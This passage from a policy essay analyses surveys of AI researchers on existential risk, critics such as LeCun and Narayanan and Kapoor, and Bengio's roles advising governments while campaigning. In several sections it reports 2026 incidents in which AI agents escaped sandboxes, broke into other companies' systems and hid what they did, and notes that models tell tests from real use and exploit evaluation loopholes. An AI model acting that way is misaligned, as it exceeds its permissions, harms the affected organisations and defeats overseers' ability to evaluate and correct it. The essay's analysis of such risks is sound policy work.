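A survey of a defined group avoids this problem, at least in principle. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, carried out the best-known one in October 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. Even so, 68% of respondents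 thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest. The respondents gave them three years before AI agents broke into outside companies, and at the time they saw only a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in 2025 its methods *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

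The survey supports some of what the campaigners want. Seventy per cent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, the closest they came to consensus on any policy question. They were divided about slowing down. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. A scientist may therefore take the risk of extinction seriously without wanting the pause that Bengio and Russell had called for that spring.

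#### The effect of wording

Grace and her colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the version about "future AI advances" in general, 10% for the version about people's inability to control future AI, and 5% for the version about AI advances within the next 100 years.

The two figures are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The means, 16% and 19%, differ less than the medians, partly because people tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

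Wording can greatly affect survey answers. Grace and her colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of some familiar unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the difference between 5% and, say, 2% still doesn't deserve much weight.

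#### The 85% who did not answer

It is harder to tell whether the respondents were typical of the people invited. In answer to a separate question, 58% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. Since 15% of those invited took part, that 58% amounts to just under 9% of everyone invited. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the non-respondents disagreed, to about 94%, if they all agreed.

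Neither extreme is plausible, but a moderate bias would be enough to change the headline result. If worried researchers were twice as likely to take part as the rest, worry would still be common in the field, but the true share would be about 41% rather than a majority, and the median would fall below 5%.

Some sceptics did not take part in the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he argued that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat.

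AI Impacts has a fairly good defence. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, the organisers paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot have produced it. But that result does not account for objectors like Dietterich, who are missing from the sample. AI Impacts suggests, from what it calls a tiny informal poll, that such objectors might make up 10% of those who did not take part, and doubts the share is even that high.

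Self-selected respondents can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before it began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the figure for AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but most of the gap probably arose because people who go to such events already worry about AI. People who sign open letters are self-selected in much the same way.

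### Later surveys with other questions

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and his colleagues at University College London asked a more open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the researchers who answered named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment or control, which Hinton would probably count as part of the same fear. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

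The team presents the 3% as a corrective to the public debate, but it does not contradict the median of 5% from AI Impacts. The 3% came from an open question, which shows what comes to mind first, while AI Impacts asked researchers to rate a danger that the survey had already raised. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance of happening eventually may still worry most about fraud, which is happening now.

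O'Donovan and colleagues' survey was larger than that of AI Impacts, with 4,260 people in the analysis, but a smaller share of those invited took part. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3% of the 99,516 invited.

The result that campaigners would most like to quote comes from Field's survey, in which 78% of the 111 respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, according to the abstract (77% in the detailed results). But 43% also agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must therefore have accepted both statements, which suggests that agreeing researchers should be "concerned" commits a person to very little.

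Field also found that respondents fell into two groups. One saw future AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, thought people could switch it off and believed others exaggerated the danger. The other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and took catastrophic risks seriously. The two groups seem to have different ideas of what AI is, which may explain their answers on particular risks. The survey had too few replies to show how many researchers hold each view.

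The most recent of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The study ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 18 of the 24 risks listed, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons.

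"Catastrophe" here includes events much smaller than extinction. A million deaths would qualify, as would $100 billion in financial losses, roughly the damage from one very severe hurricane. The numbers are also hard to take literally. If eighteen risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% likely. These risks overlap heavily, so the probability they actually imply is lower. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

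Members of a Delphi panel read one another's reasons, which can correct misunderstandings but may also draw members towards the majority and make their errors more alike. Many of these panellists work on AI governance or safety, so the study is better evidence of how such specialists rank the risks than of what the whole field believes.

| Survey | People who answered | Share of those invited | Question | Result |
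|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading AI venues | 15% | Chance of extinction or similar | Median 5%, or 10% when the question named loss of control |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI-related papers | 4.3% | The one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 people with machine learning training or experience | 10% | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% or 78% agreed |
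| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts | A panel, not a sample of the field | Chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of them |

### LeCun's case against alarm

The events of 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he's completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blamed the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes. The Korean news site iNews24 reported that he gave fuller reasons on 12 October at a meeting on industrial AI in Seoul.

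LeCun thinks current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, it mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, and it does not understand the physical world well enough to predict what will happen next. He wants to replace it with systems that can. Many researchers have shared his doubts about current methods. O'Donovan and his colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. But AI has advanced a great deal since then, and a machine built to LeCun's design might be harder to control than today's.

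LeCun's exception for software also weakens his argument. The agents that broke into other companies' computers needed to be good at software but didn't need to know how objects fall. He could fairly answer that hacking a start-up falls far short of ruling the world.

His next reason is that AI improves gradually and in many areas at once, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. Those who fear an intelligence explosion reply that progress may not stay gradual. Respondents to the 2023 survey were split on this. Their median estimates were about an even chance that the argument for such an explosion is broadly right, but only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI.

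LeCun also believes that engineers can make AI safe. He said in Seoul that they can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that developing AI under suitable safety standards is safer than building a jet aircraft. But teaching a chatbot to refuse a question about explosives is a different task from stopping an agent that breaks a rule to finish its work. Aircraft became safe partly because regulators certify each design and investigate every crash, and Bengio asked the Security Council for much the same oversight of AI. If LeCun's confidence depends on good standards, he and Bengio disagree less about engineering than about whether companies will adopt them without being forced.

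In a 2019 article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate, a wish that evolved in social animals such as humans. Safety researchers reply that a system would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it had no desire for power, an argument known as instrumental convergence. The 2023 survey gives LeCun some support. Of 11 traits that advanced AI systems might have by 2043, taking action to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

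LeCun's explanation, which blames the sandboxes for the incidents, accounts for how the agents got out but not for why they attacked anyone once they were outside. The containment letter left open the possibility that the agents had goals their developers never intended. An engineer who accepts LeCun's explanation would still want to know why the agents attacked, because the next sandbox may fail too.

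### "Normal technology" and harms in the present

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, object to the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superhuman agent. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because building useful products takes much longer than inventing the methods behind them, and organisations then need years to change how they work. They expect adoption to be especially slow in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

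Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to affect the world. They argue that people can decide what a system can access, however capable it becomes. Companies can limit its permissions, monitor it, build in ways to stop it and have people check its work, all without first giving it perfect values. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would put an AI system in charge of something vital before it had proved reliable on lesser tasks. They want governments to make society more resilient, for instance through better cybersecurity, and fear that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies.

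O'Donovan and colleagues conclude, in a borrowed phrase, that most AI researchers see AI as a "normal technology". Their open-ended question cannot establish this, because someone who names misuse as the greatest worry may be thinking of engineered viruses, and may also believe that superintelligence is close.

The incidents of 2026 support parts of the normal-technology view and cast doubt on others. If the cause was weak containment, ordinary security practice was the right remedy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. But their confidence also depends on companies withholding access until a system has proved reliable. The agents took access nobody had given them, at companies that know more about AI than almost any customer will.

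Other critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument through the press. Timnit Gebru, who studies the harm AI does to marginalised groups, regards the existential threat as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity, and complained that the idea distracts from what matters now. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted governments to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

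The critics say the distraction works in several ways. Warnings of doom make AI sound powerful, which attracts investors and encourages nations to race to develop it. The warnings also let technology executives dominate the debate and argue for regulating themselves, and they lead politicians to legislate for imaginary systems while real ones harm people. If the critics are right, Hinton's warnings do harm even if he is sincere.

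Swoboda and colleagues answer that the critics have not shown cause and effect. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Academics and others with nothing to gain signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement alongside executives. More money for AI could also pay for work on both present and future harms. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, which is a reason to check these replies carefully. They do show that the critics still have to prove their case, but distraction may still occur.

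Since the summer of 2026, present and future harms have been harder to separate. An AI agent that hacks a company without instructions does immediate harm to people, and it is also an early example of what Bengio fears. Strict rules on testing would address both kinds of harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from this disagreement. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that when experts disagree so deeply about how their own machines work, their field is immature. In most fields immaturity is reassuring because it limits what people can build. Physicists who were still arguing about the structure of matter, for example, could not have built a nuclear bomb. AI companies, however, can "grow" more capable systems without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement does not prove their thesis. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who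 takes the lack of consensus as a sign of safety, but it gives no reason to prefer Hinton's estimate to LeCun's, since both men work in the same immature field.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Campaigners have a practical reason to want a consensus. In 2015, psychologists studying climate change, led by Sander van der Linden, proposed the gateway belief model. In this model, people who hear that scientists agree first raise their estimate of how many do. They then become more convinced and more worried themselves, which slightly increases their support for action. In a typical experiment, participants read that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that people are changing the climate. This usually raises their estimate of scientific agreement a lot and their support for policy a little.

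Researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook applied the model to AI in two preregistered experiments, reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). Participants who read that scientists agreed about socially beneficial AI perceived more agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. These in turn increased their support for AI research and their willingness to tell others about it. Hope mattered more among participants who thought scientists work well together, and beliefs mattered more among those who did not.

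None of this shows that a consensus message would help Hinton. These participants read good news and ended up supporting more research, whereas Hinton is warning of danger and asking for limits. Fear can make people act, but unlike hope, it can also make them stop listening. The public also hears LeCun contradict Hinton, often in the same news report. A claim that experts agree may lose its force, or damage trust in the speaker, once a famous expert denies it.

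Climate campaigners can cite a 97% consensus because surveys and literature reviews support it. Nobody has a comparable figure for loss of control or for a ban on superintelligence. AI campaigners can honestly say that 70% of the AI researchers in a large survey wanted safety research to be a higher priority, but that is a much milder message.

### A formal process at NeurIPS

Surveys record what researchers think before they have discussed a question. Bommasani (2025), a researcher at Stanford, proposes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, organise researchers to work out a common position. Bommasani points out that existing efforts do not do this. The International AI Safety Report, for instance, records where experts already agree but does not try to bring about new agreement. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people from universities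 and companies around the world in 2024, so researchers could claim that a position reached there represents the field.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors from among them, aiming for a range of disciplines, institutions and regions. The authors debate until they reach reasoned agreement, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and can record dissent. Governments then review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

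Bommasani suggests some small trials before anyone builds something so elaborate. NeurIPS could appoint a standing group to work through the year, create a track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, hold debates, and run surveys before and after the conference. A survey of everyone who attends would show what share of them hold a given view, which an open letter can't show because it counts only the people who signed.

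He would begin with narrow technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a law to require and where to set the threshold above which rules apply. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of computation used to train a model, but researchers disagree about whether computation is a good guide to risk. A career in machine learning counts as expertise on these questions more than on whether to ban superintelligence.

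Some researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its scope. Others will say the field is too divided. He answers that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely too, and that people with opposite views of the future can still agree on how to measure something. The conference also depends heavily on money from the AI industry. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, but they would have to be stricter than those for reviewing papers, because a threshold could cost a sponsor billions.

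Bommasani acknowledges the complaint that IPCC authors, who must reach agreement, tend to settle on the expected outcome and play down the extremes. In AI, experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a NeurIPS panel might give ministers sound advice on which models to regulate but say very little about extinction, which is the reason Hinton and Bengio want those models regulated.

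## Advising governments while campaigning

Bommasani's NeurIPS panel is only a proposal, but governments already get collective scientific advice on AI from two official projects, and Bengio leads both. He chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs a scientific panel at the United Nations. Neither project is allowed to recommend policies to governments, but Bengio often does so in his own name. He signed all four of the open letters and asked the Security Council to license frontier AI. Officials who read his reports therefore have to judge how much his campaigning might influence them.

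### Pielke's four roles

The usual terms for this problem come from *The Honest Broker* (2007), in which the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles a scientist can take towards policy. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no part in decisions. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions without telling them what to prefer. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy and so tries to narrow the choice. An honest broker sets out a range of options and their likely consequences, so that decision-makers can narrow the choice themselves according to their own "preferences and values" (Pielke, quoted in *Devaluing Science*, The New Atlantis).

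According to The Working Waterfront, Pielke has explained the roles by describing a visitor who asks the locals where to eat. A pure scientist hands over the government's guide to healthy eating. An arbiter names the three or four places that serve lobster by the water. An advocate sends the visitor to McDonald's, perhaps because a nephew works there. An honest broker provides a list to choose from.

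The right role for a scientist depends on whether people agree about values and on how uncertain the facts are. When a tornado is approaching a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so a good forecast almost settles what they should do. Facts about pregnancy do not settle whether abortion should be legal, because people disagree about what matters. Pielke thinks pure scientists and arbiters are useful in situations like the tornado. When people disagree about values or the facts are very uncertain, a scientist who wants to take part has to choose between advocacy and honest brokering.

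| Role | Suitable conditions | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Shared values, low uncertainty, no decision to inform | Publishing a paper on how neural networks store facts |
| Science arbiter | Shared values, low uncertainty, a decision to inform | Telling a minister whether models can recognise a safety test |
| Issue advocate | Disputed values or high uncertainty, and a wish to narrow the choice | Asking the Security Council to license frontier AI |
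| Honest broker | Disputed values or high uncertainty, and a wish to widen or clarify the choice | Comparing licences, liability, a ban and no new rules |

The debate over limits on frontier AI involves values as well as facts. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but people disagree about how much growth, medical progress or military advantage to give up for safety, and scientists disagree about the danger. Scientists can act as arbiters on some narrower questions, such as how an agent got out of its test environment.

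Pielke regards open advocacy as an honourable part of democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which scientists claim only to report the science while using their authority to promote a policy. The audience then mistakes a political argument for a factual one, and people who dislike the policy may distrust the facts too. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, he has accused the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, of slipping assumptions into its analysis in this way.

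Pielke's critics doubt that honest brokers are as neutral as they sound. His ideal draws on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, in whose view experts clarify the choices and others decide. A reviewer in American Scientist thought "guided democracy" was a better name for this, since whoever lists the options has much power over the result. For instance, a broker on AI policy has to decide whether a worldwide ban is realistic enough to include.

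*From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, from 4S, a society of scholars who study science, presents an alternative from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. His "thoughtful partisan" admits that all analysis serves some interests and values, but uses it to help people solve a problem together rather than to narrow their choice. Pielke concedes part of the criticism in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, where he writes that any individual will find it very hard to act as an arbiter or honest broker on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. Committees are better placed to do so, although someone has to lead them.

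### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for a shared account of the evidence at their first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The British government commissioned the resulting International AI Safety Report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to a press release from the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the latest edition in February 2026.

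Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to senior advisers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, so governments can criticise the text through their nominees but cannot block it. The nominating countries for the edition include China but not the United States, which may make it easier for American officials to ignore the findings.

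Bengio brought people who disagree with him into the project. Sayash Kapoor, who sees AI as a normal technology, belongs to the writing group. His co-author Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser, as is Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. Hinton, Russell and Yao are also senior advisers. LeCun is not a contributor. With so many critics reading the drafts, Bengio would find it hard to insert his own opinions unnoticed. But being listed as an adviser does not imply endorsement, since a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments, any individual contributor or even Bengio, as chair.

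The project's sponsors banned policy recommendations. When the interim version appeared in 2024, Bengio explained in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that it contained none, "as requested". The 2026 edition keeps the rule, but readers do not always notice. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reported that the experts recommended layering several safeguards. The mistake is easy to make, because the statement that several safeguards work better than one sounds like advice to anyone who wants to avoid an accident.

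On matters that divide experts, the writers mostly describe a range of possibilities. They consider it plausible that AI progress will slow or stop by 2030 for lack of data or energy, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. LeCun and those who fear an intelligence explosion could both accept this range. It is honest about the disagreement, but a minister with a limited budget would also want to know which outcome is more likely. For this edition, the team used forecasts from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute to make the scenarios more specific.

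The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is fair to both sides, but it presents the main problem as one of timing, and some critics of the campaign do not think better timing would justify the policies.

It is easier to suspect Bengio's influence in the report's choice of subjects than in its wording. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio's foreword explains that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. That reason is sensible, but the change also brought the report closer to the dangers he campaigns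 about. Even if the new edition is accurate throughout, critics who think talk of extinction distracts from present harm would see the narrower scope as a political choice.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets three-year terms for the panel's 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's FAQ. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then proposed 40 names, which the Assembly approved in February 2026.

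Even the appointment of the panel was political. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that a member state asked for a vote on the whole list of experts, which Mexico's representative regretted. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* says Ukraine was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

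The 19 women and 21 men on the UN's AI panel come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. They include computer scientists, doctors, economists and a philosopher. In March they elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 have their main job at a large American technology company. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, recalls that governments widely agreed the panel should be independent of such companies.

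Candidates have to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The Assembly did not require the panel to publish them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, think the disclosures should be published. They note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, whereas the IPCC has a committee review its own in confidence. They also want to know how much the panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) gave and on what conditions.

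Germany also helps fund LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. Nothing suggests that this has affected the panel's findings, and Tucker and his colleagues say they have no evidence of capture. But readers may be more suspicious if they discover the link themselves than if they read about it in a published declaration.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its members warned of a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. They also covered subjects including jobs, health care, languages, children's rights and disinformation. They could not yet draw confident conclusions in some areas, including how AI affects employment and how much it helps people make biological weapons. The panel published a shorter brief on loss of control in September and,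 according to its website, plans to publish its next annual report in May 2027.

At the launch, Ressa described the report as the minimum on which all the members agreed. She said that forty people who have to reach agreement do not move towards the most alarming claim. The report's own disclaimer is looser, saying that the members broadly agree but need not endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel smoothed over disagreement when its job is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They also suspect that frontier AI and catastrophic risk are prominent because they interest some of the panel's best-known members as research topics.

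Ressa and her critics may both be right, because seeking agreement moderates a committee's claims about a subject without determining which subjects it studies. A panel can spend most of its time on catastrophic risk and still describe that risk cautiously. Readers could judge the choice of topics better if the members explained their ranking.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the panel on different grounds. He argues that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which makes its attempt at neutrality political. If a definition presents AI as acting by itself, policymakers may put more effort into controlling the machine than into holding its makers responsible.

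### Relevant to policy but not prescriptive

The General Assembly asked the AI panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", closely following the IPCC's formula. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and an assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and no government or UN office approves its findings. This makes it faster and more independent, but it also gives governments less reason to feel bound by the results, because a minister can more easily dismiss findings that their own delegation has not approved.

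At the launch on 1 July, several journalists pressed the co-chairs for recommendations. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. An AFP reporter asked whether the IPCC had not already tried describing the science without prescribing anything, and failed. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. People who had seen that process had advised the UN to separate science from policy, so it had created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate forum where states discuss what to do.

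He added that many scientists, including himself and Ressa, are very active in policy discussions outside the UN. So his solution is to separate the institutions while the same people work in both. Ressa switched roles in a similar way during the briefing, when she said she was no longer speaking as a chair and then said that citizens should act if their governments did not.

Even the panel's official text sometimes makes recommendations, despite the restriction on doing so. In a passage on chatbots and children, its members write that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". This shows how hard it is to describe a danger at length without suggesting a remedy. Guterres was not bound by the restriction, and he told governments not to wait when he introduced the report.

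### Loss of control in the reports and in Bengio's speeches

The International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Its opening summary says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Seven months later, Bengio told AFP that humanity was "losing control". His tone was very different from the report's, but over the summer AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which the February report could not have taken into account.

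On 21 September the UN panel announced its brief on the Hugging Face attack in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. According to the release, the panel's "default interpretation" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control.

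Bengio's comment in the same press release is more dramatic. He says researchers had long warned that losing control requires three conditions, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that "all three came together in a real system". The panel put careless security first, but Bengio treats it as only one of the three. Two days later he addressed the Security Council and added the demand for licences, which the panel could not have made under the non-prescriptive formula.

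These statements are compatible. Bengio and the panel start from the same incident, but he places more weight on the agents' goals and less on the poor security. Although Bengio co-chairs the panel, its default interpretation is close to LeCun's explanation of the incidents. This strengthens the panel's authority, because a body that merely repeated its chair's opinions would probably have put the misaligned goals first.

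His wording can still mislead when he speaks as a chair. In the press release for the July report, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is true, but scientists cannot give such a guarantee for many other technologies either. A minister would learn from the statement that the danger is possible, but not whether it is likely, and may mistake it for a finding about probability because it comes from the head of a scientific panel.

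Officials should also avoid counting the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio leads both, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. The panel also cites the report. If the two agree about loss of control, their agreement partly reflects the same judgement.

### Experiments on advocacy and trust

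Many scientists fear that people will stop believing them if they campaign. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in the summer of 2014 and published the results in 2017. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him, according to a team member's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?* The researchers varied the post, from reporting a finding to calling for a specific policy.

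Five of Dr Wilson's six posts did no harm to his credibility or that of his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists than previously thought*. The exception was a post calling for more nuclear power plants. Jacobs reports in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* that the researchers cautioned scientists against very specific proposals. But Dr Wilson lost no credibility when he asked for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which is also a specific policy, so how people feel about a policy may matter more than how specific it is.

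"No harm" here means no harm large enough for the experiment to detect. With about 200 people reading each post, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, by the standard power formula. A drop that large would move a typical reader's trust from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. The study could easily have missed a smaller drop, and a scientist who campaigns for years might suffer many of them.

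In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues presented people with a scientist who spoke about flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. The scientist either gave only information or also supported a solution, which was controversial in some versions and uncontroversial in others. Advocacy raised the scientist's credibility in some combinations of topic and solution and lowered it in one. Much depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

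Taking sides between political parties appears to be more damaging. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang told some of the 4,260 Americans in the study that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less, requested fewer of its articles about vaccines and lost some trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose.

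Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). In most countries, most people trusted scientists and wanted them to take a larger part in policymaking.

| Study | What the scientist or journal did | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues, 2017 | Wrote one of six Facebook posts about climate change | Harm only from the call for more nuclear power |
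| Beall and colleagues | Gave information or supported a solution on one of four subjects | Higher in some combinations, lower in one |
| Zhang, 2023 | Endorsed a presidential candidate | Large fall among the other candidate's supporters, little change among his own |

Applied to AI, these results suggest that Hinton and Bengio risk little by asking for better safety tests, more by asking for something many people dislike, and most by appearing to belong to a party. Hinton came close to this last risk when he blamed Trump for the state of American science. The superintelligence statement was harder to place on one side because Steve Bannon was among its signers. However, the experiments tested members of the public who read a post or a news item. A diplomat who has worked with Bengio for two years knows far more about him than those readers knew about Dr Wilson, and may judge him differently.

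### Separating the roles or declaring one's values

Bengio could address the conflict between his roles by declining to sign letters or ask for particular laws while he chairs an official assessment, much as a judge stays out of election campaigns. Officials who oppose licensing could then read his reports without wondering whether he had arranged the evidence to support it. His own argument that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences supports this separation, because one person can mix the two as easily as an institution can.

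The rule would also silence the people who know the evidence best, at a time when they think governments have perhaps a year or two to act. It would be hard to apply fairly, since LeCun has expressed his opinions just as publicly, and anyone with a senior job at an AI company has an interest in the outcome. A panel of only experts without known opinions might consist mainly of people who had thought little about the subject or kept their opinions private.

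Scientists can instead declare their values and keep advising governments while campaigning. According to The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, Pielke thinks all four roles are important, provided scientists are open about which one they occupy. Bengio largely meets this condition. He does not hide his campaigning, and at the UN he told journalists about it without being asked, so the charge of stealth advocacy does not fit him well personally.

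It could still apply to the reports, because a reader who knows that Bengio favours licensing still does not know how the panel chose its topics or which objections it left out. To remedy this, Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish its members' interests and its method of choosing priorities, set out competing views where members disagree, and make members stand aside when they have a conflict of interest. These rules would protect readers from the bias of any chair, whether or not that person had signed a letter.

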